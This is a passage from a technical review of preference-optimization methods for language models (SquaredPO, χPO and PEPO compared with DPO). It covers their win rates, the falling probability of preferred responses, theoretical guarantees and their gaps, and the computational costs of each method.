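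Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR with LoRA adapters (small added weight matrices) at β = 0.01. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's summaries with those of the original model.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO's win rate holds steady, but at a level barely distinguishable from no improvement. A method that hardly changed the model would look equally stable. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, after one pass, the three methods were nearly tied. (They did not tune the settings for SquaredPO, so it may be able to do better.)

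SquaredPO has a clearer effect on displacement. Preferred responses still lost probability, but much less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses that became less likely during DPO's first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a small Qwen2 model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 36% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

### Keeping what several policies agree on

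χPO treats a high likelihood ratio as a sign of uncertainty, which makes sense only if the responses in the data came from the reference policy. In UltraFeedback they came from a mixture of other models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, illustrate the problem with three actions. The data contain the best action 93% of the time, but the reference policy chooses it only 0.025% of the time and nearly always takes a worse one. At β = 0.001, χPO fails to find the best action.

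χPO would have failed here even with more data. The best action's reward advantage is 0.5, so even with the true rewards its likelihood ratio could be at most about 495, which corresponds to a probability of 12%. A limit on likelihood ratios caps the probability of any response that the reference policy rarely gives, whether the response is good or bad.

PEPO measures uncertainty by disagreement between policies. It splits the preference pairs into L disjoint subsets and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it. (The exact rule first puts the policies on a common scale.) Suppose that two policies both give response A a probability of 0.5. One gives C 0.49 and D 0.01, and the other does the reverse. The minima for A, C and D are 0.5, 0.01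 and 0.01, so the final policy produces A about 96% of the time.

This removes errors that differ between members, but not errors they share. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Members that start from the same model may all make this mistake, and the minimum would then preserve it.

Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for the tabular case, in which every response to every prompt has its own parameter. Apart from logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most about

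√(C* e^R |X||A|²/N),

for |X| prompts, |A| possible responses and N pairs. C* is the coverage of the comparison policy, measured against whatever distribution produced the data, which the developer needn't know. A second bound shrinks like 1/(βN), so it is better when β is large.

The theorem is not useful in practice for text. With 10^235 possible responses, the bound is extremely large, and the theorem requires about 3,800 members for a single prompt at 95% confidence, while the experiments used two to four. Even in a simulation with 20 possible responses, three members did best, although the formula gives 32.

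The proof also has trouble with unanimous labels. PEPO adds a shift λ to the margin inside the logistic loss, so a smaller margin gives the same loss. The theory sets λ from the label counts, which makes it infinite when all the labels on a pair agree. The proof then subtracts infinity from infinity to obtain a finite margin. It also fits each pair's margin separately, although margins must add up across three or more responses (the margin of A over C is that of A over B plus that of B over C). In the theory, margins stay finite because it explicitly restricts policies to those with margins within 2R. In practice λ was a constant 0.1, so the loss on a pair labelled once has no finite minimiser.

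In the main experiments, Barla and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the trained models' answers to AlpacaEval 2 prompts against those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when L was at least three for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and at least two for the 7-billion-parameter models. At its best checkpoint, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on Llama, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. On Mistral the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

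The evidence on late decline is weakened by a difference in training length. Each of PEPO's L members trains on only 1/L of the pairs, so it takes 1/L as many steps per pass as DPO. With three members, a policy takes as many steps in three passes as DPO takes in one. Some of PEPO's stability could therefore come from shorter training, and a single policy trained on one subset would have been a useful control.

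DPO's evaluation loss was a poor guide to when to stop training. The checkpoint with the lowest loss did not have the best win rate, and checkpoints with higher losses often gave better answers. Barla and colleagues' conclusion that early stopping can't solve the problem follows only for stopping based on the loss, because a developer can also compare sample answers from each checkpoint, as they did.

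### Assumptions, limits and costs

| | χPO | SquaredPO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses assumed by the theory | reference policy | none specified | any fixed distribution |
| Guarantee on quality | yes, for general policy classes | none | yes, for the tabular case |
| What it limits | ratios far above 1 | how far the rejected response must fall | responses that any member finds unlikely |
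| Minimiser on a pair labelled once | only with the clip | no | only with a limit on margins |
| Main extra cost | further settings to tune | none | several policies at generation |

PEPO's extra computation comes mostly at generation. Training four members in parallel on four processors cut the time per pass from 3.6 hours to 0.9, and the members share one frozen base model. But drawing exactly from the agreed distribution means sampling from one member and rejecting answers to which the others give low probability. As training went on, almost all answers were rejected, and evaluating one model on AlpacaEval 2 took about 80 hours. The main experiments instead use the members' minimum probability for each word, which cut the time on the same hardware to 1.25 hours. This version has a weaker guarantee, because Barla and colleagues don't bound its estimation error. PEPO also doesn't produce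 a single set of weights, so it suits only the last stage of training.

In the tabular case, χPO's bound grows more slowly with the number of responses than PEPO's. But it depends on coverage as favourably as PEPO's only if β is tuned to the comparison policy's coverage, which a developer doesn't know. No DPO-like method yet has such a guarantee for both general policy classes and data of unknown origin.

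Both guarantees also assume the Bradley–Terry model. For arbitrary preferences, a natural goal is a policy that no other policy can beat head to head. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this when the data are only required to cover one such policy, even when the raters are known to follow one of two candidate preference models. Their iterative version of χPO needs the data to cover, for every policy, some policy that does nearly as well against it as any other.
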